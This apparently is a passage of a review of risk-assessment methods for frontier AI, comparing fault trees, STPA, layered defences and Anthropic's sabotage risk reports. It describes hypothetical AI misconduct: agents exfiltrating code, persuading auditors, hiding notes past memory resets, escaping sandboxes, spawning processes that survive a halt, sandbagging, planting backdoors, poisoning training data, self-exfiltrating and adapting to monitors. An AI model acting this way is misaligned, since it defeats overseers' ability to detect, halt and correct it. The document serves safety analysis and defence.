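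This network includes nodes for defences, so it can represent the balance between attack and defence. Bayesian networks can also represent a common cause by linking one node to several others. An analyst could enter an incident as an observed state and recalculate the probabilities of everything connected to it, which is close to what a precursor programme does.

One drawback is that somebody has to supply many probabilities. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no causes needs 8, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. The arrows in a standard network also cannot form a loop, so the network cannot directly show attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other.

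*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of harms. Assessors start with features of an AI system, such as its capabilities, specialist knowledge and available tools, and trace forward to the harm these could cause. They also start with the parts of society that could be harmed and trace back to the features that could cause that harm. Working in both directions may reveal pathways that a list of familiar attacks would miss, but Murray and colleagues think it produces a potentially overwhelming number of scenarios to choose from.

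Assessors then place each scenario in one band for likelihood and another for severity, and a matrix converts the two into one of ten risk levels. The bands span orders of magnitude because Wisakanto and colleagues think it is unwise to seek precise probabilities when data are scarce. The top of the ransomware estimate's range is about 200 times the bottom, which supports their view.

Bands are less useful for working out how close an incident came to disaster. According to Murray and colleagues' summary, the framework estimates likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that a capability exists, that somebody misuses it if it exists, and that any misuse causes harm. If somebody misused an AI without causing much harm, the first two conditions would already be met. Any further failures needed for a disaster would fall under the third, and the assessor would have to break it into steps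 to identify them.

### What 22 experts could not settle

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Murray and Wisakanto co-wrote it, so some of its criticisms come from people who built the models.

Researchers have not agreed on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk. Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks make different assumptions about how harm unfolds, so two teams that modelled the same risk differently would struggle to compare their results. The workshop participants leaned towards keeping several models. Two models might give different estimates of the damage but show that the same safeguard would prevent the most, which would still help somebody decide what to do. Basin and colleagues similarly defended the first reactor estimates as a way to rank events.

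Most current models assume that their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified. An AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so several steps of an attack would become easier at once. Modelling these links takes a lot of work, because five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45. The ransomware model, for example, assumes that the number of gangs does not depend on the success rate of attacks, although more gangs would presumably try them if AI made them more likely to succeed.

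Incident data are also poor. Records often omit which tools the attacker used and what the AI contributed. Workshop participants worried that AI developers publicise their successes but not their failures. Near misses, which a precursor programme needs as data, are not well documented either.

Even the baseline for ordinary crime will become harder to measure. Murray and colleagues relied mostly on statistics from before criminals widely adopted AI. As more criminals use it, fewer attacks made without AI will be available for comparison.

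### Why misuse is easier to model than loss of control

The ransomware scenario comes much closer to passing the four tests than ASI-PATH does. Its end state is clear, because two analysts could agree on whether a gang had stolen and encrypted a company's data. Its nine steps include the further failures, but they cover only one path and omit the AI company's safeguards.

ATT&CK also gives outside analysts a shared vocabulary for classifying an event, and the scenario is specific enough for them to see when an event does not fit. For example, analysts would need a different model if the gang got in through a phishing email. The team published its reasoning for each baseline probability, so critics can dispute the probabilities one at a time. It also gave reasons for its estimates of AI's effect, but critics have little data to check those estimates against.

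The scenario ends in a crime that costs about $0.8 million. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, sets its threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The dollar threshold is about 1,250 times the cost of the crime. An analyst would need to add further steps to reach it, such as a single software flaw that exposed thousands of companies at once. The method is also weakest for extreme losses, because experts estimate the average damage, which probably understates the risk when a few rare attacks cause most of the harm. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling those cases separately.

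The method is also meant to cover loss of control, where an AI system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it, but most of its testing has been on cyberattacks. Criminal gangs were attacking companies long before AI could help them, so an expert can start from a known figure and estimate how much AI changes it, but there is no such figure to start from for loss of control.

The same problem arises with new kinds of crime. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If nobody does this today, the baseline is zero attackers and zero attempts, and an expert has to estimate an absolute number instead of adjusting a known one.

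Jackson and colleagues add that loss of control has no equivalent of ATT&CK, so two teams would not start with the same list of steps. That list might also change during an incident. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that an AI system, unlike a pump or a generator, can find and exploit ways to fail that its designers never considered. Human criminals also invent new methods, but defenders have seen them do so many times, which is why ATT&CK exists.

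ATT&CK only partly fits the agent that escaped its sandbox. It has terms for much of what the agent did, including breaking into a server and sending files out, and an analyst could estimate how likely each step was to succeed. A ransomware gang that had stolen the files would then demand money, but an analyst can't use ATT&CK to predict what an agent with unknown aims would do next.

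## Hazard analysis that replaces failure chains with control loops

The reactor trees and the ransomware model both represent an accident as a chain of events that continues because successive barriers fail. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects that many accidents in complex systems happen even though no component has failed.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) includes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The spacecraft used engines to slow its descent, and its software had to shut them down at touchdown. Sensors on the legs detected the landing, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. These signals were expected, but nobody had included them in the software's requirements. The developers had also set the software to start running earlier than necessary to even out the load on the processor. It registered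 the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors, software and engines had all worked as designed, and a backup copy of the software would have made the same mistake.

An event tree could include this accident, because a branch shows only whether a barrier held, not why. The Duane Arnold analysis covered operators' actions as well as broken equipment. But an analyst has to think of the branch first, and one who went through a list of parts asking how each might break would probably miss this one. Failure statistics would not help either, since the software would have done the same thing on every flight with those signals.

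*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) treats safety as a control problem. An accident happens when nothing keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits, and a broken part is only one possible reason for that.

### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method that Leveson and her colleagues built on this idea. It has four steps.

1. The analyst lists losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as a death or a leak of secrets. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. A release of toxic gas from a chemical plant is a hazard even if the wind happens to blow the gas away from the town.
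2. The analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Each controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, sends control actions to a process and gets feedback from it. The controller decides what to do using a process model, its picture of the process's current state. The lander's software had a wrong process model, because it registered a landing that had not happened.
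3. The analyst looks for unsafe control actions. Each control action can cause a hazard in four ways: the controller does not provide it, provides it when it does harm, provides it too early, too late or out of order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.
4. The analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might act unsafely. The feedback might be wrong, for example, or the controller might have conflicting goals. Other scenarios explain why a correct action might have no effect.

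Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) that timing and duration could be especially hard to get right when people control a much faster AI. Their table of prompts for the fourth step includes one about an AI that has goals its designers did not intend and obeys a kill switch only when this does not interfere with those goals. The table covers a simple system in which people operate a process that contains AI, but not AI agents that interact with each other. Barrett and colleagues consider it an open question whether the approach would work for superintelligence.

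### A safety argument for an untrusted agent

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues sketched one for an AI company whose agent runs research experiments on secret code. The company does not know whether it can trust the agent, so it relies on safeguards meant to work even if the agent tries to deceive its supervisors. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to this setup, focusing on the risk that the agent would send the code outside the company.

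The control structure includes two AI monitors that judge how suspicious the agent's work looks, and a human auditor who inspects it. A layer of software passes work between them and resets the agent's memory between tasks. A team of developers can shut everything down. Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards, then worked four unsafe control actions through to loss scenarios:

- The developers detect an attempted theft but delay the shutdown because the company wants urgent research finished. Security staff lack the authority to insist.
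- The software orders a memory reset, but a bug leaves the memory intact and nothing checks whether the reset worked.
- The agent persuades the auditor to approve malicious code.
- The agent hides notes in files that it has permission to edit, so it can continue a plan after its memory has gone.

In the last scenario, the memory reset works perfectly. The scenario with the auditor depends on a technical factor and a human one, because the agent must be able to reach the auditor and the auditor must be open to persuasion. The company regularly tests its auditor with simulated attacks, but a good score would not show how the auditor would respond to an agent that had gradually won their trust.

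Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be exhaustive. Mylius argues that STPA made explicit several factors that a stronger safety case would address, including the auditor's susceptibility to persuasion and the security staff's lack of authority, though he accepts that other systematic methods might have found them too. He worked from a published description, so the exercise does not show how much STPA would add at a real company whose staff already know its weak points.

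### Loss of control without a single failure

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026) gives a broader analysis. It models a generic AI company that uses a coding agent internally, based on what leading developers have published about their safeguards. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes to the company's systems in time to prevent serious harm.

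They rejected fault trees and event trees because these miss hazards that arise from interactions, and gradual loss of control may have no clear initiating event. They also rejected a calculation like the one for ransomware because loss of control lacks the agreed steps and past cases which that calculation relies on, and tests of how models are inclined to behave are still immature. One member of the team works at SaferAI, which built the ransomware model.

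The team used three methods side by side. With one, they checked whether a written plan describes complete control loops, and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in the public documents. For example, the documents name an executive who can authorise temporary use of a new model before a full audit, but nobody who can pause or restrict a model. Companies may have assigned this power without saying so publicly.

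For the STPA, the team used an AI model to generate about 250 loss scenarios, which a second AI grouped into 35 types. Many involve delay. For example, safety staff might stop an agent only after it had done damage, because the alert reached them late or they had to wait for approval. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring of internal coding agents takes about 30 minutes to review a session, which is enough time for an agent to take many actions.

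The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, is used to find accidents that build up from ordinary variation in people's work. At the modelled company, one set of policies determines the agent's permissions, the rules for code review and the thresholds for alerts. Pressure to work faster could loosen all three together over several months, even if each change looked reasonable. A reactor analyst would recognise this as a common cause, which a tree with fixed failure probabilities would not capture.

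Reviewers could also lose their independence. They read the agent's explanation alongside its code, so they may check only that the two match. As the agent writes more of the company's code and tests, reviewers increasingly judge its new work against its earlier work.

These are hypotheses about how safeguards could weaken, and Carlucci and colleagues had no operating data to test them. The third method also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that is trying to evade its monitors.

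### Halting a run after an alert

Suppose a monitor warns overnight that a company's agent is trying to send source code to an outside server. The staff on duty are supposed to halt the run. The table shows how this control action could go wrong, drawing mainly on the two analyses above.

| Problem with the halt | Example | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Staff leave the agent running | The alert is lost among routine ones, or each team thinks another is handling it |
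| Wrong | Staff halt an agent that is behaving normally | The alarm is false, or staff confuse two runs |
| Too early | Staff interrupt a change halfway through and corrupt a database | An earlier incident has made them overcautious |
| Too late | Staff halt the run after the code has left | The alert sits in a queue, or managers want the work finished |
| Ends too soon | Staff restart the agent before fixing the flaw it exploited | The company is in a hurry to resume work |
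| Lasts too long | Staff keep the agent offline after fixing the flaw | Nobody has set a rule for restarting |
| Ordered but ineffective | Part of the agent's work continues | The agent started other processes that survive the halt |

A needless halt can be dangerous as well as expensive, because staff who have seen several false alarms may hesitate over a real one.

Now suppose the staff halt the run 40 minutes after the alert. During that time the agent tries to send the code, but a network filter blocks it. An analyst can record this near miss as a halt that came too late, then use the list of causes to investigate the delay.

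### What the four tests show

STPA partly passes the test of defining an end state. The analyst can choose any loss, and two people could agree on whether secret code had left the company. They might disagree about "loss of human agency or control" over a codebase, another loss that Carlucci and colleagues list. Both AI studies also cover only harm to the company. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately exclude harm to society from their model, so it does not show what would separate a theft of code from a catastrophe.

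The method is better than either ASI-PATH or the ransomware model for identifying further failures, especially failures of people and organisations, but it does not show how failures combine. In the overnight example, a late halt and a faulty filter would appear as separate entries, with no AND gate to show that the theft needed both.

An analyst can also use STPA to classify an observed event by finding the control action involved and how it went wrong. Investigators can use the same control structure in Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory, a companion method for studying accidents. If an event involves a controller or control action that the diagram lacks, the diagram is incomplete. But two analysts could classify the same event differently. Mylius classifies the failed memory reset as a control action that the controller did not provide, whereas the handbook covers correct control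 actions that have no effect in the fourth step.

The method fails the test on probabilities because it produces none. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by how serious the losses are, but this does not rank scenarios that lead to the same loss. Its definition of a hazard also assumes the worst outside conditions, while a precursor analyst needs to know how likely those conditions are.

Leveson regards the lack of probabilities as a strength. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), she argues that nobody can accurately predict the likelihood of accidents in new systems, and proposes rating the strength of the available controls instead. She describes a naval vessel that entered service after its operators ignored an STPA analysis and relied on the official risk assessment. Within two months it hit a nuclear submarine, and the accident sounded to her like one of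 the scenarios in the analysis. The story shows that the official assessment was incomplete, but one accident cannot show whether STPA is generally better at identifying which scenarios matter most.

### Combining control loops with trees

In *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Koivisto (2025) compared STPA with an existing fault tree for the backup cooling system of a spent fuel pool at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. The fault tree included 40 ways for components to fail and four operator errors. STPA identified all of these and described the human errors in more detail, but Koivisto thought it offered little benefit for the extra time it took. The handbook, by contrast, claims that STPA needs much less time and money than older methods. The Loviisa system was a difficult case for showing STPA's value, though, because it has no automated control, and Leveson's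 objection applies most strongly to systems that depend on software.

The two approaches can work together. Williams and Clark (2019), in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis*, added unsafe control actions to a fault tree for a hypothetical reactor's water supply. The original tree had 36 combinations of failures that would disable the system, and the expanded tree had 256. Of the new combinations, 100 involved no hardware failure. This supports Leveson's objection but also shows that a fault tree can include such accidents once someone has identified them.

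Williams and Clark did not estimate probabilities for the 256 combinations. *Integrating Fault Tree Analysis with System Theoretic Process Analysis* (Weglian, Riley and Gibson, 2023) uses a fault tree to rank unsafe control actions by risk. This approach needs a fault tree of the system, which reactor analysts usually have. An AI company would first have to draw one covering its monitors, reviewers, network filters and shutdown procedures.

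The company could then collect data for the branches. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies report figures such as the time between an alert and an intervention, and drills could supply others. If the network filter missed 1 attempt in 20 during drills, the analyst of the overnight incident would set the probability of the late halt to 1 and estimate a 5 per cent chance that the code would have left the company. That estimate would be too low if whatever delayed the staff had also weakened the filter.

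## Layered defences and the failures that layers share

A company without a fault tree can still list its safeguards and, after an incident, count how many were left. It needs to identify the layers that any sequence of events would have to get through, but it does not have to foresee every sequence. The count relies on defence in depth, the principle that several layers of protection should stand between a failure and serious harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes five levels for a reactor in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), from high-quality construction to emergency response outside the site. Each level is there in case the one before it fails.

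### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, apply the principle to anything that could end humanity. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows enough people to survive and rebuild. The probability of extinction from a given risk is then:

p = c × g × e.

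Here c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

Suppose, for illustration, that c is 1 in 10, g is 1 in 20 and e is 1 in 50. The probability of extinction is then 1 in 10,000. If the catastrophe happens but people keep it local, an analyst can set c to 1, as a reactor analyst would, and that probability rises to 1 in 1,000.

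The formula does not require the layers to be independent, because g and e are conditional on the earlier layers having failed. But using it requires estimates of g and e, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give no figures. They also leave out interactions between layers, such as when travel restrictions slow a pandemic but also delay research on a treatment.

Some conditions can weaken several layers of defence at once, such as regional wars that make international cooperation harder. One disaster can also weaken the defences against another, as happened before the deadliest accident in aviation history. An attack at one airport diverted planes to a second, which became so congested that planes had to taxi on the runway used for take-off, where two of them collided.

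### Slices of Swiss cheese

AI safety researchers often picture defence in depth as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a safeguard, its holes are the conditions in which it fails, and an accident happens when the holes line up. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) lists safety culture, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), anomaly detection, information security and transparency among the possible slices.

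Layered defence is now a standard idea. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats defence in depth as a core principle of risk management, but adds that attempts to bypass AI models' safeguards still succeed at a high rate. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommended layers that are "independent and overlapping", and warned that they would not generally be enough for complex risks to society as a whole.

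A fault tree of the Swiss cheese picture would have a single AND gate with one branch for each slice. This tree is simple to draw but hard to use after an incident. When the agent in the earlier example escaped its sandbox, an analyst could say whether anomaly detection had worked, but not whether transparency had "held", because transparency, like safety culture, mostly affects how well the other safeguards work.

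*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failures are random, when risk depends on how a system is structured. For example, the pressure to work faster that Carlucci and colleagues described would weaken several layers of defence at once.

### After people lose control

Most work on loss of control is about preventing it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes layers of defence for after it has happened, when AI systems are operating outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

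Response starts with containment, which means denying the AI the infrastructure it depends on, such as data centres, networks and electricity. People must then remove the threat before they lift the restrictions, or it could return. Gruetzemacher distinguishes two kinds of incident that need different responses:

- In an accidental loss of control, systems interact too quickly or depend on each other too closely for people to intervene. Automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt trading when share prices plunge, can separate the systems until people have investigated.
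- In an adversarial loss of control, an AI intentionally undermines human control. People authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

The measures fall into three classes. Class 0 affects no more than a single data centre, Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, and Class 2 shuts down infrastructure so widely that it could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. A tree for these incidents would therefore need a branch in which containment works but itself causes a catastrophe.

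Resilience also has two parts. One keeps containment possible, for example by fitting power stations with physical shutdown controls that nobody can bypass over a network. The other helps society survive containment, for example by securing food supplies. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable. If so, response and resilience are not independent, because a country with poor food reserves may also hesitate to contain the AI.

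The scheme is difficult to apply to small incidents. The sandbox escape looks like Class 0 because the company's own engineers ended it within a day. But regaining control was not extremely costly, so by the scheme's definition the escape was not a loss of control. Gruetzemacher also acknowledges that the boundaries between classes are unclear, and that the scheme includes no guidance on how to tell an accidental incident from an adversarial one as it unfolds.

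### How nuclear and aviation analysts count layers

Other industries have rules for counting what was left. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) includes a "safety layers approach" for events that did no harm at places such as fuel plants and shut-down reactors. The rater considers which further failures would have caused an accident, but does not calculate their probabilities. If the worst possible accident belongs at the top of the seven-level scale, the ratings are:

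| Safety layers left | Rating |
|---|---|
| More than three | 0 |
| Three | 1 |
| Two | 2 |
| One or none | 3 |

Under the manual's rules, a layer should generally fail no more than about 1 time in 100. Two warning signals that feed a single safety switch count as one layer, and an alarm counts only if somebody can and will respond in time. Raters can also raise the rating by one level when failures share a common cause. In one example, a voltage surge knocked out two of a reactor's four backup power supplies and could easily have knocked out all four, so the rating rose from 1 to 2.

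Suppose the company in the sandbox example claims to have had four layers: the sandbox, a monitor, an alert to the engineers, and the engineers' power to shut the agent down. Under the nuclear rules, the last three count as one layer because none of them can stop the agent on its own, so only one layer remained once the agent had left the sandbox.

The rating would then depend on the worst accident that could have followed. Nuclear raters work this out from the amount and type of radioactive material and how it could spread. An AI analyst has no equivalent measure, and people who disagree about AI catastrophe disagree about what that worst accident could be.

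The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes a more numerical method in *The common European risk classification scheme*. The method gives each of eight barriers a fixed weight from 1 to 5. After an incident, the analyst adds up the weights of the barrier that stopped the accident and any later barriers that remained.

Suppose two airliners with over 100 seats each are on course to collide, and a cockpit warning prompts the pilots to turn away. The warning has a weight of 3. Two later barriers, last-moment recovery and "protections" (which include luck), have a weight of 1 each. The total is 5, which gives a risk value of 1,000. If the warning had failed and the pilots had swerved at the last moment, the total would have been 2 and the risk value 100,000.

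Every two points of weight reduce the risk value by roughly a factor of ten, so adding weights has the same effect as multiplying failure probabilities. The result is reliable only if the barriers fail independently or the weights already account for dependence between them.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose an AI company has four layers of defence, and each fails 1 time in 10. If they fail independently, all four fail together 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose that each layer still fails 1 time in 10 overall, but 1 time in 100 a shared cause defeats all four. Testing each layer separately would show no change, but joint failure would be about 100 times more likely.

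| Probability | Independent layers | Layers with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| All four layers fail | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| The last two fail, given that the first two have failed | 1 in 100 | About 55 in 100 |
| All layers fail after the company adds a fifth of the same kind | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 100 |

The middle row matters most for analysing incidents. When the first two of the four layers fail together, the shared cause is more often than not the reason, and it defeats the other two as well. An analyst who counts those two remaining layers as protection could therefore underestimate the risk.

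The last row shows why adding layers can achieve little. A fifth layer with the same weakness barely changes the joint failure rate, whereas one that also fails 1 time in 10 but is immune to the shared cause would reduce it to about 1 in 1,000.

Experiments with software give good reason to expect layers to fail from shared causes. Leveson, who developed the control-loop method, and John Knight tested whether programs written independently to the same specification would fail independently. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 versions of the original program written by AI coding agents, and again found substantial shared failure.

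Safeguards for AI agents can also share failures. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on an agent's proposed actions using 560 actions that should have been blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5 per cent of them. If their misses were independent, both judges would have missed the same action in about 1.1 per cent of cases, but they did so in 5.2 per cent. When one of the judges was paired with a set of fixed rules, both missed only 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent that independence predicts.

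This suggests that safeguards that work in different ways make better layers than similar ones. It does not prove that the judges have the same flaw, because some actions may be harder for any judge to assess. Yang estimates that this difficulty accounts for 32 to 62 per cent of the link between judges.

### Weaknesses that alignment techniques share

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined seven techniques for making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend:

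- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely.
- AI feedback: another AI does the rating, following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which may learn to do better than its supervisor.
- Debate: two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the combined work.
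- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then alter them.
- Scientist AI: developers build a system that explains the world and answers questions but does not pursue goals.

They then considered seven conditions in which a technique might fail.

| Condition | Techniques that might fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
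| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good intentions | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
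| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Models apply their safety training in dangerous ways in new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share six conditions, the most of any pair. Human feedback shares five with each of them. These three techniques are therefore the most likely to fail together, and they are also the easiest to combine because all three are easy to add to current training methods.

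Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, dangerous generalisation, which makes them a promising pair if developers can combine them. Scientist AI and iterated amplification also have few weaknesses, but both are costly. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the others. The fifth layer in the arithmetic above supports this argument.

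The table gives tentative judgements, and Dung and Mai's discussion departs from it in places. They mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion but write that it may be prone to both. The analysis also identifies conditions under which techniques might fail without estimating how likely failure is. Two techniques might both be vulnerable to a sudden jump in capability, yet one might fail in half of such cases and the other in very few. Finally, the analysis leaves out monitoring and other safeguards that limit harm from a model whose training has failed, the layers that matter most in an incident like the sandbox escape.

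### When the model is the shared cause

Unlike a flood that happens to reach two pumps, a capable AI model could recognise several safeguards and adapt its behaviour to all of them. The model would then be the shared cause of their failure, even if the safeguards had no parts in common.

One failure that layers can share is an AI faking good intentions during training, which threatens four of the seven safety techniques that Dung and Mai examined. Shared failures can also extend beyond the developer's safeguards. Gruetzemacher separates adversarial incidents from accidental ones because an adversary adapts to the response. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that a deliberate actor could even anticipate people's plans for surviving a catastrophe.

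Failure rates from ordinary tests are less useful when an adversary can adapt to the safeguards. Yang's tests included no such adversary, so layers that looked independent there might still fail together against one.

A model could adapt to a safeguard only if it recognised the safeguard, had a reason to avoid it and was able to do so. Some barriers also depend on physical or mathematical limits that knowledge alone cannot remove, so Gruetzemacher wants resilience to rely on such barriers. None of these works estimates how often a model would adapt to several safeguards at once.

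An incident analyst therefore needs to know which layer failed and why. If an agent left its sandbox because of a chance fault, the other layers might keep their usual failure probabilities. If the agent recognised the sandbox and deliberately worked around it, the analyst should raise the failure probabilities of any other safeguards it could recognise, but has little basis for deciding by how much.

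### A count without a sequence

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do well on the first of the four tests because extinction is an unambiguous end state. Gruetzemacher's end state is less precise, since two analysts could disagree about whether regaining control would be "extremely costly". The Swiss cheese model doesn't specify an end state, so an analyst has to choose one.

Listing the layers that remained after an incident only partly identifies the further failures a catastrophe would have required, because it doesn't show how events would have reached those layers. After the sandbox escape, society's response and resilience both remained, but knowing this doesn't explain how an agent with a few stolen files could have tested either one. Counting layers also assumes that every route to disaster passes through all of them. A filter on outgoing data can block theft, but it doesn't stop an agent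 from deleting the company's own database.

The nuclear and aviation methods have rules for placing an event, and an AI company could borrow some of them, such as the rule that an alarm and the person who answers it count as one layer. The AI schemes have no comparable rules. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that the boundaries between their three layers are blurred and that one measure may strengthen several of them.

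The schemes also give no grounds for multiplying the layers' failure probabilities. Yang's approach partly solves this by testing the layers together and measuring how often all of them fail. A company could use that figure without assuming independence, but only for the kinds of behaviour it had tested. Response and resilience are much harder to test, because nobody can rehearse a global catastrophe enough times to estimate a failure rate.

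## Anthropic's list of pathways to catastrophe

Outsiders built all the risk models described so far, and most of them couldn't see an AI company's safeguards. Anthropic, which uses its Claude models for much of its own research, has probably published the most explicit threat model of any developer. A threat model describes how a system could cause a given harm, including who or what acts and through which steps. Anthropic's lists pathways from misbehaviour by an AI model towards catastrophe and gives reasons for thinking each one unlikely.

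### Three reports in ten months

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed Claude Opus 4 in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They defined sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They listed nine pathways and judged the overall risk very low but not negligible. They were least able to rule out a model leaking its developer's secrets to harm the company, which was also the pathway furthest from direct catastrophic harm.

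The leaks pathway is missing from the February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which focuses on Claude Opus 4.6 and lists the other eight:

| Pathway | What the model does |
|---|---|
| 1. Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | Holds back effort across many safety tasks |
| 2. Targeted sabotage of safety research | Spoils particular experiments or findings |
| 3. Code backdoors | Leaves hidden weaknesses in software for future misaligned models to use |
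| 4. Poisoned training data | Plants material that makes future models misaligned |
| 5. Self-exfiltration | Copies its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to outside computers and runs there |
| 6. Persistent rogue internal deployment | Keeps running inside the company without people's knowledge or permission |
| 7. Sabotage at other AI developers | Undermines research at another well-resourced AI company that uses it |
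| 8. Sabotage in governments | Undermines decisions in a major government that uses it |

The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) keeps these eight pathways but narrows what counts. In February, Anthropic included innocent mistakes that a model might make when the stakes were high. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August edition, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the new edition excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. He thinks this is an error, because much of the harm in OpenAI's recent incidents was a side effect of models pursuing something else. A precursor programme would include such mistakes, since a reactor analyst counts a closed valve whether or not somebody meant to close it.

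### How much a model would have to do

In the February report, Anthropic rates each pathway by how often the model would have to act, how complex its actions would be, and how much each mitigating factor reduces the risk. These factors resemble those in the pilot, where Anthropic (2025) considered how much reassurance came from the model's limited capabilities, its apparent goals, the company's ability to detect and respond to misbehaviour, and anything specific to the pathway.

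Frequency matters because each harmful action gives the company another chance to catch the model. Suppose monitors catch 1 harmful action in 20. A model that needs to act only once will go undetected 95 per cent of the time, but a model that needs to act 50 times will go undetected throughout only about 8 per cent of the time. This assumes that the monitors have an independent chance of catching each action, but in practice a disguise that evades the monitors once may evade them all 50 times.

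Complexity matters because a model that makes mistakes on long tasks will probably also make them in a long plot. Opus 4 was unreliable at tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. The pilot's evidence was therefore strongly reassuring about pathways that require long, careful and well-hidden work, but less so about any that a single action could complete.

That reassurance weakens as models improve. By February, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. A complexity rating therefore applies only to a particular model and, unlike a pump's failure rate, doesn't stay useful for years.

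### An end state that nobody could observe

Anthropic's pathways end at intermediate outcomes rather than catastrophes, because Anthropic defines sabotage in its February report as tampering that raises the risk of catastrophic outcomes in the future. A footnote gives the example of raising the existing likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half. If that likelihood were 2 per cent, an increase of half would bring it to 3 per cent. The extra expected harm would be half that of the original 2 per cent, which is why Anthropic ranks sabotage close to the catastrophes themselves.

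Core damage is an intermediate outcome too, but it is a physical state that inspectors can confirm. Some of Anthropic's pathways also end in something that people could confirm, such as a model's weights being on somebody else's computer. It would be much harder to establish that a model had held back effort on safety research, because nobody knows exactly how well it could have done.

Nobody could observe the likelihood of catastrophe rising from 2 to 3 per cent. Two analysts might agree that a model had spoiled an experiment but disagree about whether this made catastrophe 50 per cent more likely. Analysts would do better to treat the completed pathway as the end state and its effect on the likelihood of catastrophe as a separate question.

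### One pathway as an event tree

A rogue deployment is a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. In Anthropic's sixth pathway, the agents run on the company's computers and stay there. The table below shows this pathway as an event tree. The initiating event is an agent's attempt to start such a deployment, and each row is a barrier that could stop the attempt from leading to catastrophe.

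| Barrier | Outcome if it fails | What Anthropic supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes, code review and blocking software stop the attempt | Unauthorised agents start running | A description of the barriers |
| Monitors flag the agents | The agents keep running unnoticed | A description of the monitoring, and an argument that people would probably notice |
| Staff shut down every copy in time | The deployment persists | A judgement that mitigation is likely |
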